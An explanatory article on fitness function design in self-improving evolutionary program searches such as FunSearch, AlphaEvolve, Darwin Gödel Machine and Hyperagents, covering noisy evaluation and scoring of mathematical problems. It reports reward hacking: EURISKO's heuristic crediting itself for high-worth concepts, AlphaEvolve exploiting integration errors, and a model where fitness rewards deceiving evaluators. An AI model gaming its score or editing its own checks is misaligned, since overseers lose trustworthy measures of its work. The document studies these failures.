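# Fitness function design as the bottleneck in self-improving evolutionary programs

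## How programs are evolved and what a fitness function does

An evolutionary program search writes software by keeping a population of programs, making altered copies of them, scoring every copy and breeding the next round from those that score well. Each program is called a candidate, and the fitness function is the rule that scores it. Researchers have evolved programs since the 1980s, mostly to fit formulas to data and to design things like circuits and controllers. Since 2023, they have also found new mathematical objects by using language models to write the altered copies. A search is self-improving if its programs can rewrite the procedure that produces the copies.

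According to the bottleneck claim, writing the fitness function for a program-evolving search is harder than getting a program to modify itself. On this view, a search with a poor fitness function gains little from a better way of producing new programs or from more freedom to rewrite its own code.

### The loop

In classical genetic programming, the computer creates the initial programs by randomly combining input variables, constants, and functions that the user has chosen, such as addition and multiplication. A 1992 book by the computer scientist John Koza established this approach as a field. Nearly all of the initial programs perform very badly, but some do slightly better than others, and Koza and Poli's tutorial chapter *Genetic Programming* describes the rest of the method as exploiting those differences. Newer systems usually start from a program that the user supplies, which can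 be as simple as a function that always returns the same constant.

A variation operator then makes new candidates from old ones. The two classical operators are mutation, which replaces a randomly chosen part of one program, and crossover, which swaps parts between two programs. The evaluator, which is ordinary code, then runs each new candidate and computes its fitness. It also has to handle candidates that crash or never finish. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that discards programs if they exceed a time or memory limit or return invalid output.

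Selection decides which candidates become parents. It is a weighted lottery and not a strict ranking, so a mediocre candidate sometimes gets through and the best one sometimes does not. FunSearch first groups programs that have identical scores on every test input, then picks group i with probability

P(i) = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T),

where s_i is the group's score and T is a "temperature". At T = 1, a lead of one point makes a group about 2.7 times as likely to breed. A lower T makes the lottery greedier, and FunSearch lowers T as programs accumulate, then resets it. The new parents go back to the variation operator and the cycle repeats until a candidate passes some threshold or the computing budget runs out.

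### Two generations with five data points

Suppose a search must find a formula for the curve y = x² + x + 1 between −1 and 1, using only five points on the curve. At x = −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, the correct values are 1, 0.75, 1, 1.75 and 3. The fitness function adds up a candidate's errors at these points, so lower scores are better and zero is a perfect fit. Many systems flip the sign and maximise instead. The candidates and edits below come from *Example of a Run of Genetic Programming*, a teaching page on the Genetic Programming Inc. website, which scores each candidate by the area between its curve and the target curve. Using five points instead simplifies the arithmetic and ranks the first four candidates in the same order.

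| Generation | Candidate | Origin | Errors at the five points | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x + 1 | random | 1, 0.25, 0, 0.25, 1 | 2.5 |
| 0 | x² + 1 | random | 1, 0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 | 3 |
| 0 | 2 | random | 1, 1.25, 1, 0.25, 1 | 4.5 |
| 0 | x | random | 2, 1.25, 1, 1.25, 2 | 7.5 |
| 1 | x + 1 | copy | 1, 0.25, 0, 0.25, 1 | 2.5 |
| 1 | x ÷ x, which equals 1 | mutation of 2 | 0, 0.25, 0, 0.75, 2 | 3 |
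| 1 | x | crossover | 2, 1.25, 1, 1.25, 2 | 7.5 |
| 1 | x² + x + 1 | crossover | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The best candidate of generation 0, x + 1, goes into generation 1 unchanged. The lottery picks the third-best candidate, the constant 2, for mutation, and a random replacement turns it into x ÷ x. (Division here returns 1 when the divisor is zero, so the candidate equals 1 everywhere.) Crossover then takes x + 1 and x² + 1, written as x · x + 1, as parents. It swaps the first parent's x + 1 with the leftmost x of the second. This turns the second parent into (x + 1) · x + 1, or x² + x + 1, which is a perfect formula. The first parent becomes x, one of the worst candidates in the table. The two results come from the same operation on the same parents and can be told apart only by their scores.

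Real runs are nothing like this lucky. They use thousands or millions of candidates and many generations.

### The goal, the score and the code

The toy run stops when the total error reaches zero, but zero error at five points does not guarantee the right formula. Take the candidate

x² + x + 1 + 100 · x(x² − 1)(x² − ¼).

The added term is zero at all five points, so this candidate also scores zero. But at x = 0.75 it returns about −7.9, while the curve's value is about 2.3.

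People often confuse the true goal, the proxy score and the evaluator. The true goal is what the designer wants, here a formula that follows the curve over the whole range. The proxy score is the number that stands in for that goal, here the total error at five points. The evaluator is the code that produces the number, including the choice of the five test inputs, the rule for division by zero, and any time limit or penalty. The score can diverge from the goal because the scoring rule is too weak, as with the five points, or because the code that implements a sound rule has a flaw. A search that raises the proxy score without progress on the true goal is gaming the score, which many researchers call reward hacking.

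How closely the proxy matches the goal depends a good deal on the task. Romera-Paredes and colleagues used FunSearch to look for large cap sets, which are collections of vectors with entries 0, 1 and 2 in which no three vectors sum to zero in arithmetic modulo 3. A computer can fully check that property and count the vectors, so the score for a given dimension is the goal itself. In eight dimensions FunSearch found a set of 512, larger than any known before. In online bin packing, the program must place items into as few bins as it can while they arrive one by one. The user wants good packing on unseen items, which a score on sample instances can only estimate. Romera-Paredes and colleagues therefore tested the evolved rule on separate benchmark sets after the search. On the set with the smallest instances, it used 5.30% more bins than a theoretical minimum, against 5.81% for "best fit",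 a standard rule. On the set with the largest instances, the figures were 2.47% and 4.94%, so the score was a decent proxy in this case, though it took extra instances to establish that.

A fitness function guides the search as well as describing its goal. This is usually explained with the fitness landscape, which the geneticist Sewall Wright introduced in 1932 to describe living populations. Every possible candidate is a point on a map, with its score as the height. Candidates that one edit can turn into each other are neighbours. A search that moves by small edits climbs this landscape and may end on a local peak, where any single edit lowers the score even though a higher peak exists elsewhere. A landscape with many such peaks is called rugged. If nearly all candidates have the same score, the landscape is flat and gives the search no direction; such a score is called sparse. The variation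 operator determines which candidates are neighbours and the fitness function determines the heights, so two fitness functions that agree on the best candidate can still give very different scores to the candidates on the way to it.

### From random edits to language models

The genetic algorithms that John Holland described in 1975 worked on fixed-length strings of characters that encoded a solution. Random edits work well on such strings but poorly on program text, because a random change to a line of code usually produces something that will not run. Koza's genetic programming instead represents a program as a syntax tree, in which each function is a node and its arguments are the branches below it. Mutation and crossover replace whole branches, so every offspring runs. The edits are still random, though, and the user has to choose the building blocks and tune the operators for each problem.

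FunSearch uses a language model to write new programs. The system picks two programs from the population, writes them into a prompt in order of score, and adds the empty header of a third function for the model to complete. This combines mutation and crossover in one step, and the model has already absorbed the common patterns of human code. Individual suggestions were often poor. The system drew on the order of a million samples for its results, and only four of 140 runs found the 512-vector cap set. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes FunSearch's successor at Google DeepMind, which prompts stronger models for targeted edits to existing code. AlphaEvolve can evolve whole files of several hundred lines in any language, while FunSearch evolved a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines. It also needs only thousands of samples, compared with millions for FunSearch.

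The strength of the model still matters. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, ran AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and compared a cheap model with an expensive one. On an easy problem, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls but still cost less overall. On a harder problem, it never found the most elaborate constructions.

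The user usually writes the evaluator, as in 1992. Koza and Poli list the fitness measure among the five things that a human must supply before a run. Novikov and colleagues write that the human defines "What?" and AlphaEvolve works out "How?". Their user provides a function that takes a solution and returns one or more numbers to maximise. In a later application, *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which concerns computation on encrypted data, a human programmer supplies the instructions, the starting code and the evaluator. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* also describes the evaluation metrics as user-specified.

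AlphaEvolve and Eureka are partial exceptions. AlphaEvolve can use a language model to grade qualities that are hard to put into code, such as a program's simplicity. Eureka, a system for training simulated robots, went further and evolved the reward functions themselves, using a language model to write them. According to *Materials science in the era of large language models*, a review article, these rewards beat expert-written ones on a large majority of tasks. But Eureka still needed a way to judge the rewards, and used simulations that tracked quantities such as how long a robot stayed upright.

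Estimates of the human effort differ widely. Georgiev and colleagues estimate that preparing one of their problems took, on average, a few hours at most. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who use AlphaEvolve for mathematics, reports that experts spent many months finding out which constraints and rewards would lead the system to valid solutions. These figures probably do not conflict, because the first is the time to set up a run and the second covers the repeated revision of a task after its early results came in.

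### Three levels of self-improvement

People use "self-improving" for searches that change very different things, so it helps to sort them by what the candidates are for.

At the lowest level, the search evolves answers. The formula in the toy run is an answer, and a FunSearch program that builds a cap set is close to being one, since running it produces the one object that the evaluator measures. The population improves over time, but the method of producing new candidates does not change.

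The search can also evolve programs that themselves search for answers, which is mostly how Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve. Each candidate is a search heuristic that gets a fixed time budget, such as 100 seconds, and its score is the score of the best object it finds in that time. They worked this way largely because a call to a language model is slow and expensive, while checking a graph or a packing often takes very little compute, so one call that yields a decent heuristic can lead to millions of tried constructions. Each new heuristic starts from the best construction so far. Heuristics that explore broadly tend to score best early in the run, and those that make fine adjustments tend to score best later. Georgiev and colleagues call these heuristics "improver" functions, but they improve a mathematical object, not another program.

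At the top level, the search evolves the procedure that produces new programs. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1987 that genetic programming should evolve its own operators, and in later work on "autoconstructive" evolution, each program carried the code for making its own offspring. AlphaEvolve reaches this level only in places, and systems that rewrite their own code go further. AlphaEvolve's language model can propose instructions for its own prompts, which evolve in a separate database alongside the solutions. Novikov and colleagues also report that AlphaEvolve sped up the training of its underlying language model, which could benefit the search only through later models. AlphaEvolve did not choose its own search settings, which Georgiev and colleagues call a significant step still to take.

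A candidate at this top level is an improver in the strict sense, meaning a program judged by the quality of the programs it produces and not by its own answers to tasks. To score it, an evaluator has to let it produce programs, then run and score those programs.

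## Why judging a self-modification can be harder than making one

A program can modify itself if it can read its own source file, edit it and run the result. Deciding whether to keep the edited version is a separate task, and in each of the systems below, people designed the rule for it, even where the program could rewrite almost everything else.

### How little machinery self-modification needs

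In *Evolution Evolves with Autoconstruction*, Spector, McPhee and colleagues describe AutoDoG, a 2016 system for autoconstructive evolution, in which programs make their own offspring. Its programs run in Push, a language that keeps a separate stack for each type of data and treats code as one more type. A Push program can therefore leave an answer on one stack and a child's genome on another. AutoDoG adds about two dozen instructions for handling genomes, such as ones that copy, delete or randomise a gene. To produce a child, the system loads the genomes of two parents, runs one parent and collects the genome it builds. The code that builds the child is in the same genome as the code that solves the task, so it also changes over the generations.

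The rule for keeping offspring took more design. AutoDoG chooses parents by their results on the task: it goes through the test cases in random order and, after each one, drops every program that did not match the best result on that case. This ignores how well a program reproduces, so a program that copies itself exactly and does fairly well on the task soon fills the population with clones, and evolution stops. To prevent this, AutoDoG makes each new program produce several throwaway children and admits the program only if those children differ from it and from each other, and if some differ from it by different amounts. It replaces a program that fails with a random one. The test does not check whether the children perform better, and Spector and colleagues acknowledge that a program can satisfy it without passing on any new way of varying its offspring.

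AutoDoG solved its benchmark, a small text-editing problem, in 5 to 10% of runs. The best earlier work on that problem succeeded about half the time.

The Self-Taught Optimizer, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues published in 2023, uses a language model to write the changes. It starts from a short program, the seed improver, which takes some code and a function for scoring it, prompts the model for better versions, and returns the highest-scoring one. The system then runs the improver on the improver's own source code. The model does not change, but any part of the improver's code can be rewritten. The system keeps a rewrite if the new improver produces better programs on average over a set of tasks. Zelikman and colleagues chose the tasks and supplied the scoring functions.

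The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) starts with one coding agent, a program that calls a language model to edit software, and lets it edit its own code. A coding benchmark scores each new version, and an archive keeps the successful ones as possible parents. The agent cannot change the handwritten routine that reads past test results and writes the instruction for the next edit. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes that routine editable too. Its DGM-Hyperagents system puts two agents into one editable program: a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that edits the whole program, including itself. In the small starting version, the task agent makes one call to a language model, and the meta agent has a command line and a file editor.

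After 100 rounds, this system had raised its test score from 0 to 0.710 at predicting which research papers a conference would accept, and from 0.060 to 0.372 at writing reward functions for a simulated robot. With the meta agent frozen in its original form, the scores were 0 and 0.213, so the meta agent's ability to edit itself mattered. Part of the gain on papers came from learning to answer in the required format, which the first version never did. Zhang and colleagues write that a fully self-referential system could also change how it evaluates agents and picks parents, but theirs could change neither in the main experiments.

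### A program's own score and its descendants' scores

Let f(p) be the score program p gets on the task. Let g(p) be the expected score of the best program found after p and its descendants have made k attempts at a new version. An ordinary evaluator measures f, but a search for programs that produce better versions has to measure g, and the two can rank the same programs in opposite orders.

Suppose program A solves 50% of its tasks and program B solves 40%. A edits its code more or less at random. One attempt in ten adds a point, and the other nine break something, so the search throws them away. B keeps notes on which edits failed, and half of its attempts add five points while the rest add nothing. Each attempt starts from the best version so far, and each version inherits its ancestor's way of editing. Then

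g(A) = 50 + 0.1k and g(B) = 40 + 2.5k.

| Attempts (k) | g(A) | g(B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 40 |
| 4 | 50.4 | 50 |
| 5 | 50.5 | 52.5 |
| 10 | 51 | 65 |

An evaluator that measures only f selects A, which is the wrong choice for any search that will run for five or more attempts. g has no single value because it depends on the budget, which the designer has to pick.

A program can score well on its task while reproducing badly. In one run of AutoDoG, a group of programs did well enough to keep breeding for about 50 generations, but their genomes shrank from around 100 genes to almost none, and the line died out. Spector and colleagues presume that the programs became too short to solve anything or to pass the variety test.

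The Darwin Gödel Machine uses an agent's task performance as a stand-in for its ability to modify itself. This is reasonable for coding, because an agent that gets better at editing other people's software should also get better at editing its own. Zhang and colleagues point out that the argument fails in other domains, because an agent that improves at poetry has not necessarily improved at changing its code. When they ran the original machine on paper review and robot reward design, its median test score was 0 on both. It reached 0.590 on paper review and 0.348 on reward design only after they rewrote its instruction routine by hand for each domain.

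They also measured something close to g with a metric called improvement@k. A meta agent gets k attempts to produce better task agents from a given starting agent. The metric is how much better the task agent with the highest validation score does on test tasks than the starting agent. Because the meta agent stays frozen, the metric leaves out any gain from improving the improver, which g would include.

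Zhang and colleagues tested whether agents from the paper and robot runs could produce good graders for olympiad mathematics, a task none of them had seen. Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine produced almost no improvement in 50 attempts. Hyperagents produced a large improvement, nearly all of it due to the meta agent carried over from the earlier runs. Yet the two systems' scores on the original tasks had not differed significantly. This is decent but not clean evidence that f is a poor guide to g. Five runs of each system could easily miss a real difference in f, and the hand-adapted agents also had to follow a fixed instruction routine that the hyperagents did not have.

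Measuring g takes many more task runs than measuring f. Zhang and colleagues repeated each measurement five times, so one value of improvement@50 required up to 250 new agents. Each agent ran on up to 100 training tasks, for a total of up to 25,000 task runs. Measuring f for one agent on the same tasks takes 100 runs.

Credit is also hard to assign. If a program's distant descendant does very well, every ancestor in between contributed something. To choose which agents to transfer, Zhang and colleagues looked for the largest gain among an agent's descendants and discounted it by the number of generations it took. That convention is sensible, but a different discount could lead to a different choice of agent.

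The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wenyi Wang and colleagues presented in 2025, builds an estimate of this kind into the search. They found that a coding agent's own benchmark score often poorly predicted how well its descendants would do, and they named this gap the metaproductivity–performance mismatch. Their system pools the test results of an agent and all its descendants so far, divides the successes by the total attempts, and favors agents with a high ratio as parents. This gives each agent a larger sample than its own tests would, without extra testing. Because the ratio is an average, a line with 20 failures and one outstanding success gets a low estimate, even though g depends only on the best descendant. A new agent has no descendants, so its first estimate is just its own score.

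### Small gains and noisy tests

Testing a program on n tasks only estimates its success rate. If the true rate is p, the standard error of the estimate, meaning the typical size of its random error, is √(p(1 − p)/n). When two programs each face their own n tasks, the squares of their errors add up. Near a 50% success rate, p(1 − p) is about 1/4, so the standard error of the difference is

√(1/(4n) + 1/(4n)) = √(1/(2n)).

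A common rule of thumb is to believe a difference once it is twice its standard error. To tell 50% from 52%, the evaluator therefore needs

0.02 = 2 · √(1/(2n)), or n = 2 / 0.02² = 5,000

tasks for each program. The number grows with the inverse square of the gap:

| True gap in success rate | Tasks needed per program |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 50 |
| 10 points | 200 |
| 5 points | 800 |
| 2 points | 5,000 |
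| 1 point | 20,000 |

Even 5,000 tasks per program are too few to detect a two-point gain reliably. With that many tasks, the true gap equals two standard errors, so chance pushes the measured gap below a two-standard-error threshold half the time. Detecting the gain four times out of five takes about 10,000 tasks per program.

Self-improving systems test agents on far fewer tasks than it takes to detect a small gain. DGM-Hyperagents tested each agent on at most 60 coding tasks or 100 papers during the search. With 100 tasks, two standard errors come to about 14 points. A test of that size easily detects when an agent has just learned to answer in the right format, but it can't distinguish a two-point gain from noise.

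Selecting the highest-scoring program makes noise in the test scores a bigger problem. If 100 programs all have a true success rate of 50% and each is tested on 100 tasks, the best of them will typically score around 62%. A search that breeds from that program is selecting for luck, since the program is no better than the others.

Testing both programs on the same tasks reduces the number of tasks needed, because only the tasks on which they disagree matter. Suppose that on 6% of tasks only the new version succeeds, and on another 4% only the old one does. The gap is still two points, but about 1,000 tasks are now enough to detect it. This should work well for self-modification because an edited program usually behaves much like its parent, although a language model's randomness adds some disagreements.

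A search can also tolerate scoring mistakes. It selects at random from many candidates, favoring those with higher scores, so it improves on average as long as the score is right somewhat more often than wrong. An archive also keeps programs that were passed over by chance, so they can be selected later. This works well when each candidate takes little compute.

Improvers take a lot of computation to evaluate. A cap set's score is an exact count, so noise isn't a problem. But an improver that calls a language model makes different edits each time it runs, so its quality is a rate even when the score of each product is exact. If half of one improver's edits help and 52% of another's do, telling them apart still takes 5,000 trials of each, by the calculation above, and every trial produces a new program that the evaluator has to run and score.

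### Why the standard must come from outside

Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 Gödel machine would, in theory, avoid both the wait for descendants and the noise. It is a program that searches for proofs about itself while it works. It may rewrite any part of its code, including the proof searcher, but only after proving that rewriting now gives more expected utility than continuing to search. Such a proof would cover everything that follows from the rewrite, including later rewrites. Zhang and colleagues call the approach impractical in real settings, and their Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proofs with tests.

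A working Gödel machine would still need someone to supply its utility function. Suppose the designer uses the five-point error from the curve-fitting run. The machine could then prove, correctly, that the formula with the wild extra term is exactly as good as x² + x + 1. A stronger proof searcher would only reach that conclusion sooner. The machine could rewrite its utility function, but only after proving that the change is useful according to the old one.

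EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat at Stanford, is an early example of what goes wrong when a program can alter the standard it is judged by. Lenat's previous program, AM, had explored mathematics by modifying concepts, and got from set theory to arithmetic and prime numbers. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reports that the share of good concepts then fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. Lenat blamed AM's heuristics, the rules of thumb that guided it, because he had written them for sets rather than numbers. He designed EURISKO to treat heuristics as concepts that it could also modify.

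When Lenat built EURISKO, making the modifications was itself very hard. In his 1983 paper on the program, *EURISKO*, he recalls that changes to a heuristic's raw code almost always produced something useless or worse. Small edits usually made sense only after he invented a language that split each heuristic into dozens of labelled slots. EURISKO's edits to its own control code always caused bugs. Language models have made both problems much smaller, so the claim that fitness function design is the bottleneck fits the 2020s better than it fits 1983.

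Each concept in EURISKO had a worth between 0 and 1,000, and some of these worths depended on facts the program could not change. Lenat had it design fleets for Traveller, a war game with hundreds of pages of rules, and test them in simulated battles. The worth of energy guns as weapons started at 500 and fell to 100 as the battles showed that a ship could carry enough armour to stop them. EURISKO's fleets won the national tournament in 1981 and 1982. Lenat says most of its discoveries were loopholes in the rules and had little use for real ships. But he wanted to win the tournament, and the simulated battles were an excellent test of that.

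EURISKO could also raise a heuristic's worth based on its records of which rule had created which concept. Johnson writes that during one run, Lenat noticed that the worth of a new heuristic kept rising. The heuristic did nothing useful. It searched for the concepts with the highest worth and recorded itself as their creator.

Lenat could not simply add a check against this, because the heuristics had access to EURISKO's code and could have rewritten the check. He eventually put a small part of the code in a protected kernel that the rest of the system could not modify. The drawback is that the system cannot improve the kernel either. Zhang and colleagues accepted the same drawback when they kept their hyperagents from modifying the scoring.

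EURISKO also relied on a human judge. About every 12 hours of machine time, Lenat went through the results, deleted heuristics he thought invalid and rewarded those he understood and liked. The fleet design took 1,300 hours, or roughly a hundred reviews, and he credited himself with 60% of the first win and the program with 40%. He also found that testing a heuristic took about ten times the effort of testing an ordinary concept, since the program might have to create and test a dozen concepts along the way.

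Most of this history comes from Lenat's own accounts. According to *Doug Lenat’s source code for AM and EURISKO*, the code of both programs has turned up in public archives, so others can now check at least some of that history.

### When fitness rises and when it does not

Even a sound outside standard does not guarantee progress. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models a population in which programs design their successors, while humans set each program's fitness by deciding how much computing power its offspring get. The possible programs form an infinite tree in which no lineage returns to an earlier program.

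In this model, fitness can fall forever. The simplest case is a tree with one branch, where each program designs exactly one successor and each successor is worse than the last. Even if the humans' standard is perfect, it can't stop the decline, because each generation has only one program to select.

What decides success over the long run is a quantity that Harris calls the lineage exponent. Let Z(s) be the total amount of offspring that one unit of program p has after s generations. The lineage exponent is

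L(p) = lim Z(s)^(1/s) as s → ∞,

which is the average growth factor per generation. Suppose program C has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while D has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have 2. After ten generations C's line has grown to 3 units and D's to 2⁹ = 512. The exponents are 1 and 2, and C's line is on its way out despite its early lead. L differs from g in that it averages over a whole lineage without end, where g takes the best program within a budget. The exponent can never be higher for a descendant than for its ancestor, since whatever the descendant's line achieves already counts towards the ancestor's.

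Harris then looks for conditions under which fitness must rise. A mild one is that every program has at least a fixed probability η of producing a child no less fit than itself. The long-run geometric average of mean fitness then stays at or above η · f*, where f* is the upper limit on the fitness the population can reach. With η = 0.1, this guarantees only a tenth of that limit, and mean fitness may rise and fall forever.

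The stronger condition is that every program has at least probability η of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and only makes more copies. If fitness also has an upper bound, mean fitness converges to f*, and nearly the whole population ends up close to it. Without an upper bound, the guarantee fails because a new program can be so fit that it outcompetes all the older locked copies, yet a large share of its children can still be worthless.

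Real systems have rough equivalents of locked copies. The curve-fitting run passed its best candidate on unchanged, and the archive in DGM-Hyperagents keeps old versions available as parents. AutoDoG, however, bans exact copies because they take over. Locked copies also take over in Harris's model under his stronger condition, with their share of the population tending to 100%. His theorem still holds because the model's population is infinitely divisible, so even a vanishing fraction of unlocked programs keeps exploring. In a population of a few hundred, that fraction would soon be zero. A real search needs to store its best programs without letting the copies crowd out everything else, and an archive is a reasonable way to do both.

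Harris also distinguishes fitness from what people want. In one version of the model, fitness is the sum of real capability and success at deceiving human evaluators, and the two traits evolve independently. Under the same strong condition, both rise to their maximum. He suggests basing fitness on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined task. That would remove the pressure to deceive people, though programs could still game the score in other ways.

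Harris acknowledges that the model is very simple. Its programs cannot merge code, which rules out crossover, and they cannot change how they design successors in response to the rest of the population. Fitness is whatever humans assign, so the model leaves out measurement noise. I would not read the theorems as forecasts for real systems, but the one-branch example shows that self-modification with a good standard does not guarantee improvement.

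### Is checking not easier than finding?

For many mathematical problems, checking an answer is much easier than finding one. To check the 512-vector cap set that FunSearch found, a computer takes each of the 130,816 pairs of vectors, works out the one vector that would bring the sum to zero, and confirms that it is not in the set. This takes a fraction of a second, whereas finding the set took a large search.

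The check is easy because the set comes with a certificate, which is data a computer can use to confirm the claim mechanically. Here the certificate is the list of vectors. A formal proof is another kind of certificate.

Some self-modifications have certificates too, or something close to one. If a program rewrites one of its routines to run faster, the improvement can be verified by proving that the old and new versions always give the same output and timing them both. EURISKO made such changes when Lenat gave it concepts about its own programming language, and AlphaEvolve's speed-up of its language model's training is also easy to measure. Bad changes are often easy to spot. DGM-Hyperagents runs each new agent on a handful of tasks first and goes no further with those that fail.

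There is no quickly checkable certificate that a self-modification will help later. A Gödel machine's proof would be one, but it needs axioms that describe how the program and its surroundings behave, and nobody can write those for a program whose next edit depends on what a language model suggests. The remaining option is to let the modified program produce descendants and measure how well they perform. For example, confirming that program B can produce a descendant that scores 65% within ten attempts means making those attempts, so checking the claim takes as much work as finding the 65% program.

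A strong descendant does not prove that a self-modification helped, because the unmodified program might have done just as well with the same budget. To find out, the evaluator has to run both lines, several times each because the results are noisy. Quick tests don't avoid this work, because an edit that lowers the score at first may be the first step toward a better design, and a quick test would reject it.

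Good self-modifications are still hard to produce. The starting meta agent in DGM-Hyperagents had 50 attempts in each of five runs at producing a better mathematics grader, and its median improvement was zero. Although it is easy to produce an edit, a useful one may well be as hard to produce as to recognise. Measurement is needed to tell which of these two difficulties limits a particular search.

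Being able to verify a search program's answers does not make it easy to judge changes to the program itself. FunSearch succeeded in four of 140 runs, or about 3%. Suppose a rewritten version doubled that rate to 6%. Each cap set it found would still be easy to check, but showing at two standard errors that the new version is better would take about 380 complete runs of each version.

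## Turning a mathematical task into a score

Cap sets are easy to score, but most mathematical questions take more work to turn into an evaluator. The designer's choices determine which answers the search can find and what a high score means.

### From a question to an evaluator

Take the kissing number, which is the largest number of unit spheres that can touch a central unit sphere without overlapping each other. It is 6 in the plane and 12 in three dimensions. In eleven dimensions nobody knows it. To set up a search for good arrangements, a designer works through five steps:

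1. Name the object and choose a form in which a program can return it. Here it is a list of vectors with eleven coordinates, one for the centre of each outer sphere.
2. Write the validity check. The centres all lie at distance 2 from the origin, and no two of them may be closer than 2 to each other.
3. Choose the quantity to optimise. The obvious choice is the number of spheres. Georgiev and colleagues instead fixed the number and minimised the total overlap, so that each pair of centres at a distance d below 2 adds 2 − d. An arrangement is valid when the total reaches zero.
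4. Decide what a candidate program does. It can build the object directly, search for it, or give a rule that works for every size.
5. Fix the instances and the time budget, such as eleven dimensions, 593 spheres and so many seconds per candidate.

The choice of form is harder for functions, because a function has infinitely many values and a program can return only finitely many numbers. On the first problem they tried, Georgiev and colleagues let AlphaEvolve propose any function, and it produced very irregular ones that exploited errors in the numerical integration. They write that they would now allow only step functions, which are constant on each of a fixed number of equal intervals.

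Validity checks often depend on precise arithmetic. Ordinary floating-point numbers carry about 16 digits, which is too few to tell two touching spheres from two that barely overlap. AlphaEvolve's team accepted a total overlap below roughly 10⁻²⁰, because they could then prove that an exact arrangement exists nearby. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes EinsteinArena, a public platform where AI agents compete on open problems. Its evaluators use 30 to 80 digits where precision matters, and exact arithmetic when the coordinates are whole numbers.

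That precision helped with the kissing number. AlphaEvolve had raised the record in eleven dimensions from 592 to 593. An agent on EinsteinArena reduced the overlap for 594 spheres to about 10⁻⁵⁰ and found that most inner products between the vectors were very close to whole numbers. Rounding them gave an exact arrangement. Agents then extended the method, and by May 2026 the record was 604.

If candidates can return objects of different sizes, the score must make them comparable. A difference basis for n is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n, and a good basis has few members relative to n. Georgiev and colleagues scored a basis with b members as b²/n, which let AlphaEvolve choose n. The previous record used 128 numbers for n = 6,166 and scored 2.6571. AlphaEvolve lowered this to 2.6390, but only after the team showed it code for a classical construction.

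Whether a candidate program should build a mathematical object directly or search for one depends on what the best object is likely to look like. Building directly favours objects with short descriptions, and many of the best objects in mathematics have them. When the best object has no visible pattern, searching works better, although people may learn little from reading the winning code.

### The autocorrelation problem, worked through

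Let f be a function that is never negative and is zero outside the interval (−1/4, 1/4). Its autoconvolution is

(f∗f)(t) = ∫ f(x) f(t − x) dx.

If f describes how likely a random number is to fall in each place, then f∗f does the same for the sum of two independent draws. The score is

S(f) = max f∗f / (∫ f)²,

and lower is better. Dividing by the squared integral means that multiplying f by a constant changes nothing. A low score requires a sum that is spread out as evenly as possible, with no high peak. This is Problem 6.2 in the study by Georgiev and colleagues, and the unknown is the lowest value that S can approach. *Grokability in five inequalities* (2026) explains why mathematicians care about it: the value determines how large a set of whole numbers can be if no number is a sum of two members in more than a given number of ways.

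Now restrict f to step functions with n equal pieces of heights h₁, …, hₙ. In the form that *EvoDuet* (2026) gives, the evaluator computes

S = 2n · max_k (h∗h)_k / (h₁ + … + hₙ)²,

where (h∗h)_k adds up the products hᵢhⱼ over all pairs with i + j = k. The formula is exact, apart from rounding. The autoconvolution of a step function consists of straight segments, so its maximum must lie at one of the corners, and the formula checks every corner.

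With equal heights, n pairs contribute at the central corner, so the score is 2n · n / n² = 2. Two pieces of heights 2 and 1 do better. The corner values are 4, 4 and 1, and the score is 4 · 4 / 9, or about 1.78. Four pieces of heights 16, 8, 6 and 5 give 256 at each of the first four corners and much less after that, for a score of 8 · 256 / 35², or about 1.67. Continuing this pattern with more and more pieces leads to the explicit formula

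f(x) = 1 / √(2x + 1/2).

The function's integral is 1, and its autoconvolution equals π/2 from t = −1/2 to t = 0 and then falls, so the score is π/2, or about 1.5708. A numerical search with only ten pieces can find a lower score, although mathematicians once conjectured that this was impossible. Before AlphaEvolve, the best numerical search had reached 1.50992.

Georgiev and colleagues approached the problem in what they call search mode, which evolves time-limited search heuristics and scores each by the best object it finds. They described a Newton-type method to AlphaEvolve, one that picks a promising direction in which to change f and then moves the best distance in that direction. AlphaEvolve evolved its own variants, and its results improved from 1.5053 to 1.5040 and then to 1.5032. The best-scoring step functions are jagged and have no obvious formula.

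A score in search mode reflects the quality of the step function more than that of the program that found it. Each program starts from the best heights found so far, so one that returned them unchanged would tie the record, while an excellent program that ran early, from a poor start, would get a worse score. This doesn't matter if the goal is a good step function, but it would matter a lot to someone trying to identify the best search program.

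Others have since lowered the record. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) presents TTT-Discover, a system that retrains its language model during the search and found a step function with 30,000 pieces. In *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the model fixed and gave it a growing set of notes on what had worked. Their result of 1.502745, from an October 2026 preprint, appears to be the current record. They reported it themselves, but anyone with the step heights can recompute it from the formula.

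| Function | Score |
|---|---|
| Equal heights | 2 |
| Heights 2, 1 | 1.7778 |
| Heights 16, 8, 6, 5 | 1.6718 |
| 1 / √(2x + 1/2) | 1.5708 |
| Record before AlphaEvolve | 1.50992 |
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | 1.5032 |
| TTT-Discover, January 2026 | 1.5028629 |
| EinsteinArena, May 2026 | 1.5028609 |
| Liu and colleagues, October 2026 | 1.502745 |

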